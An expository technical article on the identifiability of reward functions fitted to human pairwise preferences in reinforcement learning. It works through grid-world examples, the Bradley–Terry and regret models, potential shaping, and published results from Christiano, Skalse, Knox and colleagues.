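# Identifiability of Reward Functions Learned from Pairwise Preferences

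## How a reward function is fitted to comparisons of short clips

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that plays a video game or moves a simulated robot, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. In a game, the score can serve as the reward. Tasks like cleaning a table or doing a backflip have no ready-made score, and a formula written by hand often leads the agent to collect reward without doing the task. In reward learning from preferences, a person instead watches pairs of short clips of the agent and picks the better clip in each pair. A program then searches for a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to every step) that would explain those choices.

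Usually more than one reward function fits the comparisons equally well. Identifiability, a term from statistics, concerns how far a given kind of data can narrow down the candidates when the amount of data is unlimited. This matters because the agent will act on whichever candidate the fitting program settles on.

### One small task

As an example, an agent moves on a three-by-three grid from the bottom left corner to a goal in the top right corner. The *state* is the cell the agent is in. The *actions* are the moves up, down, left and right, and a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was. Each step gives a *reward* of −1, and the run ends when the agent reaches the goal. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the run, so the shortest route, which takes four steps, has a return of −4, and a route with two wasted steps has a return of −6.

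A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *value function* gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows the policy from there on. An agent that picks among the four moves at random takes 27 steps on average to get from the start to the goal, so the starting cell has a value of −27 under that policy. An *optimal policy* has at least as high a value in every state as any other policy. This grid has many optimal policies, because up and right both shorten the route from the start, and the agent may take either or choose between them at random.

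Many tasks also have a *discount*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With a discount of 0.9, the four-step route has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729, or about −3.44. A discount of 1 leaves delayed rewards unchanged.

### From clips to a reward function

Most later work builds on the method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train agents on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it. Their system has two neural networks, one for the policy and one for the reward function, and runs three processes in parallel.

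In the first process, the agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the reward that the reward network currently predicts. The second process cuts the agent's recent behaviour into segments (short runs of states and actions) and shows them to a person in pairs, as clips of one to two seconds. The person answers with one of four buttons, which *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows as "Left is better", "Right is better", "It's a tie" and "Can't tell". The third process refits the reward network to all the answers so far. The person keeps comparing clips throughout training, because a network fitted only to early clips can predict reward badly for later behaviour.

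Christiano and colleagues gave their hired raters written instructions to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only events they saw in it. In the Atari games, raters were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. This is close to asking them to add up the good and bad events inside the clip, which is what the mathematics assumes they do.

The mathematics starts from the partial return of a clip, the sum of the predicted rewards inside it. For a clip A with k steps,

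R(A) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(sₖ, aₖ),

where r is the reward network's output for a state s and an action a. The probability that a person prefers A to another clip B is then

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above the other.

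In the plain grid, every step has a reward of −1, so any two clips of equal length have the same partial return. To make the clips differ, we can add mud to the centre cell and give a step into it a reward of −3. Clip A shows two steps onto dry cells, with a partial return of −2. Clip B shows one step onto a dry cell and one into the mud, with a partial return of −4. The difference is 2, so if people choose as the formula assumes, the fraction who pick clip A is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 88 in 100.

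That number assumes that a logistic function links scores to choices and that a clip's score is its partial return. Together, these two assumptions make up the partial return model. The logistic link is known as the Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Chess ratings use the same idea, estimating the chance that one player beats another from the gap between their ratings. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects the arguments that have led people to the model and proves that, under plausible constraints, it is the simplest model of paired comparisons by one explicit measure. Simplicity is a good reason to try a model first, but it isn't evidence about how people judge clips. The dispute over whether people instead judge by regret, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best ones, concerns only the second assumption.

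Fitting the network means choosing r so that the answers people actually gave come out as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues do this by minimising the cross-entropy loss,

loss(r) = − Σ [ μ(A) log P(A over B) + μ(B) log P(B over A) ],

where the sum runs over all recorded pairs. If the person chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. A tie puts one half on each, and the system throws away pairs marked "can't tell". In the muddy grid a person who picks the dry clip adds −log 0.88, about 0.13, to the loss. One who picks the muddy clip adds about 2.13, and a reward function that rated mud less harshly would bring that figure down. Training shifts the network's predictions until no small change lowers the total any further.

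The formula adds up the rewards in a clip without a discount, so a good event counts the same at the beginning of the clip as at the end. Christiano and colleagues remark that a discount would also have been reasonable, and they use one (0.99 or 0.995 per step) when they train the policy. They also assume a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the better clip is. In the example, this changes 0.88 to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.05, or about 0.84. It also keeps one careless answer from dominating the fit, because a single answer can add no more than about 3 to the loss. Without this assumption, the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the gap between the clips' total rewards widens.

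Their working system fits three reward networks, each to its own random resample of the answers, then puts their outputs on a common scale and averages them. When choosing which pairs of clips to ask about, it gives priority to those on which the three networks' predictions differ most, although in some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

### What the original experiments achieved

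Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The agent never saw the true reward, which they used to measure its performance. They changed the tasks so that runs no longer ended early when, say, the robot fell over, because such endings reveal part of the goal. For comparison, they replaced the human with a program that chose the clip with more true reward and declared a tie when the two were equal.

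On the robots, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as the program's, depending on the task. On one task they were better, apparently because the raters had been told to favour a robot that stood upright. The Atari games took 5,500 human comparisons, and the results were less consistent. In the racing game Enduro, the agent beat one trained on the game's own score, while in Qbert the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level. Each experiment with human raters took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

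In another demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. There was no true reward to check the learned one against. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that its researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and that the result was "a lot less elegant".

The formula is still in everyday use. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert (2025) names the 2017 work as the field's primary reference and opens the chapter on reward models with the Bradley–Terry version. For language models, the state is a user's prompt and the action is the model's whole reply, so each "clip" is one step long and there is usually no discount. Training on human preferences has since become one of several stages, alongside training on supervised examples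 and training with rewards that a program can check.

### What it means to identify a reward function

The 2017 experiments show that the method often works with a few hundred or a few thousand answers. They don't show that the fitted reward function is the right one, and more answers would not fix some errors. Suppose that people choose exactly as the partial return model assumes and that comparisons are unlimited. Repeating a pair often enough reveals its choice probability to any precision, but nothing else about the pair. No amount of data can therefore distinguish two reward functions that give every pair the same probability.

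In the muddy grid, subtracting 1 from the reward for every step changes a dry step from −1 to −2 and a step into the mud from −3 to −4. Clips A and B now score −4 and −6. The difference is still 2, so the probability of preferring A is still 0.88. The difference and probability are also unchanged for every other pair of clips of equal length. The two reward functions still give equal probabilities if the model allows for 10% random answers, because that adjustment depends only on the original probability.

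Specialists have known about this ambiguity from the start. Christiano and colleagues shift the network's rewards to an average of zero because the comparisons do not determine their overall level. Recent reviews treat the ambiguity as standard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, states that pairwise data identify only differences in reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the reward function that maximises the likelihood of the preferences is not unique in general, but becomes unique once the reward of some reference action is known.

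This ambiguity in the reward function is often harmless. In the muddy grid, the best route under either set of costs is to walk round the mud in four steps, and the best moves from every other cell are also the same. An engineer who wants only a good policy can therefore use either set. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether the ambiguity matters. Let f(r) be the unlimited data that a reward function r would produce, and let g(r) be what the engineer wants to compute from r, such as its set of optimal policies. The data are sufficient if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g.

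Researchers use "identifiable" in two easily confused senses. Skalse and colleagues ask for an exact description of what the data leave undetermined. In their terms, a data source determines the reward *up to* a set of changes when two conditions hold: every change in the set leaves the data unchanged, and any two reward functions that produce the same data differ by some change in the set. The second condition guarantees that the set includes every change the data cannot reveal. Whether the set is small enough depends on how the reward function will be used.

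Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, define identifiability as a property that a preference model either has or lacks. They imagine a data set in which every possible pair of segments of some fixed length appears infinitely often, with answers generated by the preference model under study. A learner then takes any reward function and discount that minimise the loss. The preference model is identifiable if, for every task and every segment length, the learner's choice always has exactly the same optimal policies as the true reward function and discount. A single task where this fails makes the model unidentifiable, so an unidentifiable model can still work well in a particular application. The learner must also infer the discount from the answers, whereas Skalse and colleagues take it as given.

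The two senses are connected, because once we know every change to the reward function that the data cannot reveal, we can check whether each one preserves the optimal policies. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) does this for a newer kind of comparison. It first finds the reward functions that no data could separate, then examines what it can still guarantee. However, matching optimal policies is a fairly lenient standard. Real training often stops short of an optimal policy, and Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, not just which ones are optimal.

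Even the lenient standard can fail in the muddy grid. Adding 2 to every original reward makes a dry step worth +1 and a step into the mud worth −1. This doesn't change any choice probability, but the agent now does best by never reaching the goal.

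## What comparisons of summed reward leave undetermined

Adding 2 to every reward in the grid keeps the agent from reaching the goal, but comparing clips of equal length cannot reveal the change. Other changes to a reward function are undetectable for related reasons. To separate these changes from the question of how people really judge clips, we assume that the partial return model describes those judgments exactly and that comparisons are unlimited.

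### A constant added to every step

Adding c to each step raises the partial return of every k-step clip by k × c, so the difference between two clips of the same length doesn't change. If the mud were shallower and a step into it had a reward of −2, a two-step clip on dry cells would be worth −2, and a two-step clip with one muddy step would be worth −3. People would pick the dry clip with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.731. After adding 2 per step, the clips would be worth 2 and 1, and the probability would still be 0.731.

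Comparing clips of unequal length would reveal the shift in per-step reward. Two dry steps have a total reward of −2 and three have −3, so people pick the shorter clip with probability 0.731. Adding 2 to each step's reward changes the totals to 2 and 3, and the probability drops to 0.269. Few studies use such pairs. *SP3O* (2026), which trains agents from segment preferences without a reward model, describes the usual set-up as comparing two segments of the same length by their undiscounted return alone.

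Adding a constant to the reward for each step can make the agent choose a worse route even when it still heads for the goal. In a larger grid, suppose a four-step route crosses one muddy cell and a dry route takes six steps. The muddy route has a total reward of −5 and the dry one −6, so the agent should go through the mud. Adding 0.75 per step changes these totals to −2 and −1.5, and the agent now takes the longer route. The constant changes how much each extra step counts against a route, and comparisons between clips of equal length give no information about its value.

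In some tasks, adding a constant c to the reward at every step doesn't change the ranking of policies. If every run from a given state lasts exactly T more steps, the constant raises every return by c × T. In a continuing task, which never ends, a discount γ below 1 makes the total gain c + γc + γ²c + …, or c / (1 − γ). With a discount of 0.9, adding 2 per step raises every return by 20. The constant can change the ranking only in variable-horizon tasks, where runs from the same state can end after different numbers of steps. Knox and colleagues use this argument as one of their three proofs that the partial return model is not identifiable in their sense, and it holds with or without noise in the answers. They report that the model did "catastrophically" badly in their grid worlds, on both synthetic and human preferences, until they added a stopgap for the missing constant.

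Christiano and colleagues shift the predicted rewards to an average of zero, which would have worked badly in the grid. If half the recorded steps were muddy, the average reward would be −1.5, and shifting it to zero would give dry steps a reward of +0.5. The agent would again do best by never finishing. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem because none of their runs ended early. When a simulated robot fell over, it received a penalty and its run continued. The Atari agents got no signal when a life or a game ended, so each game became one continuous run.

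Their own reason was that endings leak information about the task, while Knox and colleagues conjecture that the wider practice of forcing tasks to a fixed length may be partly due to the partial return model's failures on other tasks. These explanations are compatible, because an early ending helps or hurts an agent depending on whether the rewards it cuts off are negative or positive, and that depends on the constant. A robot whose run stops when it falls could learn to stay upright only because its predicted rewards were above zero.

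Another remedy is to let clips run past the end of the task. If the reward stays at zero after the goal, a two-step clip that reaches the goal on its first step contains only one step's reward. Comparing it with an ordinary two-step clip is like comparing clips of unequal length, which determines the constant, provided that people judge the step after the goal as worth nothing.

### Potential shaping

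*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* describes a constant shift as the only invariance in ordinary single-objective preference learning. This holds for the total scores of whole runs, but the rewards of single steps are less determined, because different step rewards can add up to the same totals.

Potential shaping is the standard way to rearrange rewards like this. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero at terminal states, and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of each step. Over a segment of n steps, the additions are

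[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

Each intermediate state appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels except γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The total depends on where the segment starts and ends and on its length, but not on the path between. (The cancellation requires the segment's score to use the same discount as the shaping.)

In the plain grid with no discount, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the goal, so it is −4 at the start and 0 at the goal. Adding the change in Φ to each step's reward changes the reward from −1 to 0 for a step towards the goal and to −2 for a step away. The best route's return rises from −4 to 0, and a six-step route's return rises from −6 to −2. Every complete run from the start gains exactly 4, so comparisons between such runs have the same results as before.

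Shaping can, however, change preferences between short clips. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it are each worth −2 under the original reward, so people choose either clip with equal probability. Under the shaped reward the clips are worth 0 and −4, and people choose the one towards the goal with probability 0.982. Shaping leaves preferences between two clips unchanged only if it adds the same amount to both, as it does when they have the same length, first state and last state.

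Unlike a constant in the grid, shaping does not change the agent's best action, because from any state it changes the expected return of every action by the same amount, −Φ(state). *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that shaping always preserves the optimal policies, and that no other addition to the reward is guaranteed to do so unless one knows more about the task. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the undiscounted case, which is that the added rewards must sum to zero around any loop. A bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, with no penalty for stepping back, breaks this rule. An agent that steps forward and back receives +2 and −1, a net gain of 1 per loop, so it can keep accumulating reward without reaching the goal. A constant of 2 per step also breaks the rule, since it adds 4 to a two-step loop.

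In a continuing task, adding a constant to every reward is a form of shaping. Setting Φ to the same number k in every state adds (γ − 1)k to each step's reward, so a discount of 0.9 and k = −20 add 2. In a task with terminal states, Φ must be zero at those states, so it can't have the same nonzero value everywhere, and adding a constant to each step's reward can change the best policy.

Shaping leaves comparisons of whole runs unchanged only if Φ has the same value at every starting state. Suppose that some runs begin in the corner and others right beside the goal. The best returns are −4 from the corner and −1 from beside the goal, and people pick the shorter run with probability 0.953. Shaping by distance makes both returns 0, so people would pick each run equally often. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that,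 for infinite runs whose course may depend on chance, shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of two distributions over runs if and only if both have the same distribution of starting states.

Skalse and colleagues work out what several kinds of comparison leave undetermined when the discount is known and below 1, and the table gives their results. "Logistic" answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known noise level, and "noiseless" answers always favour the higher return. An impossible step is one the environment never produces, such as a jump across the grid, and an unreachable step is one the agent cannot get to from any starting state.

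| Theorem | People compare | Answers | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | Fragments of any length | Logistic | Rewards of impossible steps only |
| 3.9 | Whole runs from starting states | Logistic | Shaping with Φ equal at all starting states; rewards of unreachable steps |
| 3.10 | Fragments of any length | Noiseless | At least the reward's scale, at most any change that keeps the order of step rewards and keeps zero at zero; rewards of impossible steps |
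| 3.11 | Whole runs from starting states | Noiseless | At least everything under 3.9, plus the scale; the full list is unknown |
| 3.12 | Lotteries over whole runs | Noiseless, by expected return | Exactly everything under 3.9, plus the scale |

The proof of Theorem 3.9 uses one run as a reference and compares every other run with it. The choice probabilities give each run's return relative to the reference, so the returns are known up to a single additive constant. If two reward functions give the same returns up to such a constant, then their returns from any reachable state onwards differ by an amount that depends only on that state. This amount is the potential Φ that turns one reward function into the other.

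Theorem 3.8 looks like good news for learning from clips, since it leaves no constant and no shaping. It doesn't apply to the usual data. Skalse and colleagues allow fragments of any length, including an empty one that consists of a single state and no steps. The empty fragment has a return of zero, so comparing it with a one-step fragment reads off that step's reward directly:

r = log(P / (1 − P)),

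where P is the probability that people prefer the step to the empty fragment. For a dry step, P is 0.269 and r comes out as −1. With clips of one fixed length there is no such zero point. Skalse and colleagues leave minimum and maximum lengths to future work.

A direct argument covers the small grid. Suppose a change to the rewards adds the same total K to every clip of n steps, without discounting. An agent in any cell except the centre and the goal can push against the outer wall n times, so the change must add K / n to each push. Replacing the last push with a move to another cell shows that the change adds K / n to that move too. A clip that ends by entering and leaving the centre shows the same for moves out of the centre. Equal-length clips therefore determine the reward in this grid up to an additive constant.

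In other environments, comparisons of summed reward may leave more undetermined. If a robot must alternate between a depot and one of several work sites, every two-step clip contains one outward and one return journey. Adding some amount of reward to every outward journey and subtracting the same amount from every return journey would leave each clip's total unchanged, so no comparison would change.

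### What noise reveals about size

In this theory, logistic noise supplies essential information. People make more mistakes when two segments are close in summed reward, so the frequency of mistakes indicates how close the segments are. Without noise, comparisons would show only which segment is better.

Knox and colleagues show the consequence with a gamble. An agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a risky one with even odds of a win or a loss, where the loss is worth −10. If the win is worth 11, the risky option averages 0.5 and the agent should take it, but if the win is worth 9, the average is −0.5 and the agent should choose the safe option. Each clip shows only one outcome, so in both cases noiseless answers rank the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss. A learner could therefore fit the answers perfectly and still choose the wrong action.

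With logistic noise, the two cases can be distinguished in principle, because people should prefer the safe outcome to a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons and to a win of 9 about once in 8,100. In 20,000 comparisons, we would expect two or three of these reversals for the win of 9 and most likely none for the win of 11. If people also answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assume, about 5% of answers are reversed anyway, and distinguishing the cases takes millions of comparisons. Dividing all the rewards by ten makes the cases much easier to distinguish, because reversals then occur in about 25% of comparisons for the larger win and 29% for the smaller one, before any random answers.

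Skalse and colleagues stress that the information about the size of differences in summed reward also depends on the form of the noise. If people picked the worse clip 5% of the time however large the difference was, even unlimited data would give only the order of the clips.

Chance isn't necessary for noiseless answers to fail. In a second counterexample from Knox and colleagues, an agent at a junction can end the run at once or take a longer road to the end. Say that the quick exit has a reward of −2 and the road takes two steps. If each road step costs 0.5, the road is better, at −1 in total. If each costs 1.5, the road totals −3 and the quick exit is better. One-step clips rank any road step above the quick exit in both cases. Knox and colleagues extend the construction to any fixed clip length by lengthening the road. (The regret model, by their proof, is identifiable even without noise.)

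Comparing whole runs from the same start solves the junction problem, because the agent can follow the highest-ranked run. It doesn't solve the gamble, because each run still shows only a win, a loss or the safe outcome. For that, people need to compare lotteries, meaning options with stated odds. A single noiseless choice between the safe option and an even chance of winning or losing distinguishes a win of 11 from a win of 9. Varying the odds until a person is indifferent also determines the size of the win relative to the loss. The person is indifferent when the chance of winning is 10/21 in the first case and 10/19 in the second. This is the classical way to measure utility from choices, and Theorem 3.12 applies it to rewards.

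Fragments of different lengths can play a similar role. In one of the examples behind Theorem 3.10, an agent has two actions, worth 1 and 1 + γ. With a discount of γ = 0.9, taking the better action once is worth 1.9, the same as taking the other twice (1 + 0.9). This tie fixes the ratio between the rewards. In another example, one step has a positive reward and every later step has zero, so the ordering of fragments is the same whatever the size of the positive reward. How much noiseless answers leave undetermined therefore depends on the task.

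Even with logistic noise, the scale of the reward is known only if the noise level is. A more general formula is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))),

where a larger β means more consistent answers. Doubling every reward and halving β changes no probability. Christiano and colleagues in effect set β to 1, so rewards come out in units of human inconsistency. For optimal policies the unit is irrelevant, since doubling all returns doesn't change which is largest. It matters once something else enters the sum. An engineer who adds a hand-written fuel cost to the learned reward has to know how much one unit of it is worth. Scale also affects training methods that deliberately trade reward against randomness in the policy.

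More flexible models of noise leave more of the reward undetermined. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the noise, so only an additive constant is undetermined. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead gives each reply to a prompt its own average reward and spread. Multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same positive number then leaves every choice probability unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the scale either. The paper proposes adding two anchors, which are the probabilities that a reply's quality exceeds each of two thresholds. For example, if a reply exceeds thresholds of 0 and 1 with probabilities 0.84 and 0.5, its average and spread must both be 1. The anchors supply the information missing from comparisons, but they require collecting two absolute judgements per reply.

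### Unknown discounts and unseen places

Knox and colleagues' third proof concerns the discount factor, which their definition requires the learner to infer. A one-step clip contains no delay, so its score is the same under any discount factor. Suppose an agent can take 5 now, or nothing now and 6 on the next step. Waiting is worth 5.4 with a discount factor of 0.9, so the agent should wait, but only 4.8 with a factor of 0.8, so it should take the 5. Comparisons of one-step clips can reveal the differences between rewards, but not the discount factor. Longer clips help only if people discount rewards within the clip. Christiano and colleagues' formula sums rewards without discounting, so under it no clip length would reveal the discount factor.

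Knox and colleagues point to language models as the most important use of one-step segments. But a language model's run usually ends with its reply, so there is no later reward to discount. Not knowing the discount matters in practice when an agent takes several steps and people judge them one at a time. In most engineering work, the designer chooses the discount.

Comparisons of whole runs also leave the rewards of unreachable steps undetermined. If a door in a training building is always locked, no run shows the room behind it, and the learned reward for that room can be anything. This does no harm while the door stays locked, but once someone opens it, the agent acts on rewards that no comparison constrained. Skalse and colleagues note that if the reachable states of the old and new environments differ greatly, the learned reward in the new one depends mostly on the learning algorithm's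 built-in tendencies.

A constant that comparisons cannot detect can also become harmful in a new environment. A reward function learned on runs of fixed length may work perfectly on such runs whatever constant is added to it. But if a robot is then trained with it in a simulator that stops when the robot falls over, a constant that makes the predicted rewards negative gives the robot an incentive to fall immediately. Potential-based shaping with the same discount factor transfers more safely because it preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

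Data from more than one environment can narrow down the possible reward functions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes earlier work that did this for rewards inferred from demonstrations. With comparisons, engineers could record some of the runs with the door open and ask people to judge those too.

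## Whether people judge clips by reward or by regret

Under the partial return model, nothing outside a clip affects how people judge it. Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge clips this way. In the plain grid, a clip of the agent going from the bottom left corner to the centre and a clip of it going back both have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts an even split. Most people would probably pick the clip in which the agent gets closer to the goal.

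Knox and colleagues give a second example with two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends, so its rewards add up to zero. The other avoids a likely crash but gets scraped, which gives it a small negative reward. The partial return model therefore predicts that people are more likely to prefer the clip of the car that is about to crash.

### How regret scores a clip

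Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the quality of the agent's decisions. Let V\*(s) be the expected return from state s under optimal play, and let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then plays optimally. The *optimal advantage* of the action is

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s).

It is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The regret of a clip with k steps is minus the sum of these advantages:

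regret = −[A\*(s₁, a₁) + A\*(s₂, a₂) + … + A\*(sₖ, aₖ)].

The regret model keeps the logistic link and gives the higher probability to the clip with less regret. If every action has a certain result and there is no discount, the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel, which leaves

regret = V\*(first state) − partial return − V\*(last state).

The corner is four steps from the goal and the centre is two, so their optimal values are −4 and −2. The clip towards the goal has a regret of −4 + 2 + 2 = 0, and the clip away from it has a regret of −2 + 2 + 4 = 4, so people should pick the first clip with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or 0.982. Shaping the reward with minus the distance to the goal as the potential gives the same probability, because that potential is the optimal value function here, and shaping with it turns each step's reward into its optimal advantage.

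The two models agree when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of a deterministic task, because the starting values are equal and the final values are zero. Two replies from a language model to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends after the reply. The choice between the models matters when the clips are fragments of longer behaviour.

The distinction between reward and regret also matters when outcomes depend on chance. If an agent can choose between a safe 0 and even odds of winning 11 or losing 10, taking the risk has no regret even if the agent loses, while playing safe has a regret of 0.5. People who judge by regret should therefore pick a clip of the loss over a clip of the safe outcome 62% of the time. That seems unlikely when they have just watched the agent lose 10. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes,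 and that training and the interface influence which one they judge. For people who judge outcomes, they suggest using the deterministic regret formula even when chance is involved, because it counts good and bad luck.

### Why regret identifies the optimal policies

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable in their sense, meaning that unlimited comparisons determine the optimal policies. The proof needs only the ranking of the clips, which can be recovered from noiseless answers.

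1. A clip has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise.
2. Clips with zero regret therefore rank above all others and tie among themselves.
3. A learner that assumes the regret model and fits the data perfectly must reproduce this order, so its reward function has the same top-ranked clips as the true one.
4. An action appears in a top-ranked clip exactly when it is optimal in that state. The top-ranked clips thus list all the optimal actions, and the optimal policies are those that use only actions on the list.

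Unlike partial return, regret depends on the discount factor even in a one-step clip. If adding a constant to the reward changes the best route, it also changes which clips have zero regret.

The fourth step can fail without a discount. Suppose the grid's only reward is +1 for reaching the goal, and steps carry no penalty. The agent can always reach the goal later, so no move reduces the best return it can get, and every clip has zero regret. A reward of zero everywhere would produce the same comparisons but give the agent no reason to reach the goal. A discount below 1 removes the problem by making reaching the goal later worth less.

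### What regret leaves undetermined

If the noise is logistic and its level is known, regret comparisons determine the optimal advantage of every action, since a clip with one bad action followed by optimal ones has exactly that action's regret. They don't determine the reward function, because potential-based shaping changes V\*(s) and Q\*(s, a) by the same amount and leaves the advantage unchanged.

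A second change, *S′-redistribution* (S′ stands for the next state), moves reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping the average the same. In the gamble, changing the rewards to −9 for winning and 10 for losing leaves the average at 0.5. Every clip keeps the same regret, so no regret comparison can reveal the change. Skalse and colleagues prove in their Lemma C.1 that neither shaping nor S′-redistribution changes the optimal advantage.

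This doesn't matter while the odds stay even, but it does if the agent's chance of winning rises to 90%. The gamble then averages 8.9 under the true reward, so the agent should take it, but an agent optimizing the swapped reward plays safe because the gamble averages −7.1 under that reward. More generally, Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 shows that data that doesn't reveal S′-redistribution can't guarantee a good policy once the transition probabilities change. Combined with the regret model, this implies that even unlimited regret comparisons don't guarantee transfer to new dynamics. This inference combines two papers, and neither states it as a result about human comparisons.

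Judgements of partial return, by contrast, show how much better winning a lottery is than losing it, provided the noise is informative. An engineer could then recalculate the average for new odds. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) suggests deliberately collecting both kinds of judgement, since partial return shows that winning beats losing and regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

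### How people judged clips of a delivery van

Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid to find out which model describes people better. A van receives a reward of 50 for reaching its destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the run. Each step gives −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick road. Some cells also contain a coin, which adds 1, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1.

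The subjects, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, first learned these rules, expressed as amounts of money, and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Knox and colleagues removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. That left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

They split the data into ten parts and held out each in turn, fitting a scale for the rewards on the other nine and measuring the cross-entropy loss on the held-out part. The mean loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for a model that gives every choice even odds. The regret model predicted best, but these losses correspond to giving the recorded answer a typical probability of roughly 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50, so both regret and partial return left much of what people did unexplained.

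A separate test does not use the logistic formula. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the clip in which the van's position improved more, measured by the change in optimal value from the first state to the last. The rank correlation was about 0.3. This is good evidence that people consider more than the rewards inside the clip, but weaker evidence that they judge by regret, since a viewer who liked progress towards the destination would often give the same answers.

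Better prediction is useful only if it leads to better policies. To test whether it does, Knox and colleagues first used 100 random variants of the delivery game. Each preference model learned from answers it had generated itself, so its assumption about how the judge chooses was always correct. Each clip showed three random moves from a random start. At every data size, with and without noise, the regret-based model led to near-optimal policies in more of the games than the reward-based model did.

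With the human answers, the regret model's advantage depended on the amount of data. Knox and colleagues divided the answers into equal parts and learned a reward function from each. With about 18 to 90 answers per part, the regret model reached near-optimal performance more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always reached it, although the regret model usually still had a slightly higher return. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial return model's results, and without that batch its policies did worse than random moves.

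All the human answers came from one deterministic grid world, and the subjects knew the reward function before they judged anything. The study therefore tests how people turn a known reward into choices, but someone judging whether a backflip looks right hasn't been given a reward function. The regret model also assumes that people recognise optimal play. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to work out from most cells, and the regret model still did better, but the assumption is less plausible for viewers with less expertise.

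Regret is also harder to compute. The optimal values change each time the learner adjusts its reward function, and solving the task again each time would be slow. Knox and colleagues instead prepare a set of policies and record how much of each reward feature, such as coins or brick road, each policy is expected to collect. Multiplying those totals by the current reward weights gives each policy's value, and the highest value approximates the optimal one. This was still slower than learning from partial return, and choosing a good set of policies may be difficult in complex tasks.

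### Fitting partial return to people who judge by regret

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why the method of Christiano and colleagues works so well even if people judge by regret. The method fits a number to each step so that the sums over clips explain people's choices. If those choices came from regret, the numbers are the optimal advantages, which the engineer then uses as rewards.

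The mistake is harmless if the advantages are exact. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, so the highest possible return is 0, and the agent gets it by choosing the action with the highest immediate reward. In the plain grid, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, a push against the wall −1, and a step away −2. The optimal policies are correct under any discount, and learning is easier because the agent doesn't have to look ahead.

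But the learned advantages are only approximate, and comparisons of equal-length clips don't determine their overall level. If the fitting program adds 1.1 to every step in the grid, a push against the wall becomes worth 0.1, and the agent can push forever without finishing. More generally, the agent learns to avoid endings if some loop has a positive total, and to seek endings if all loops have negative totals.

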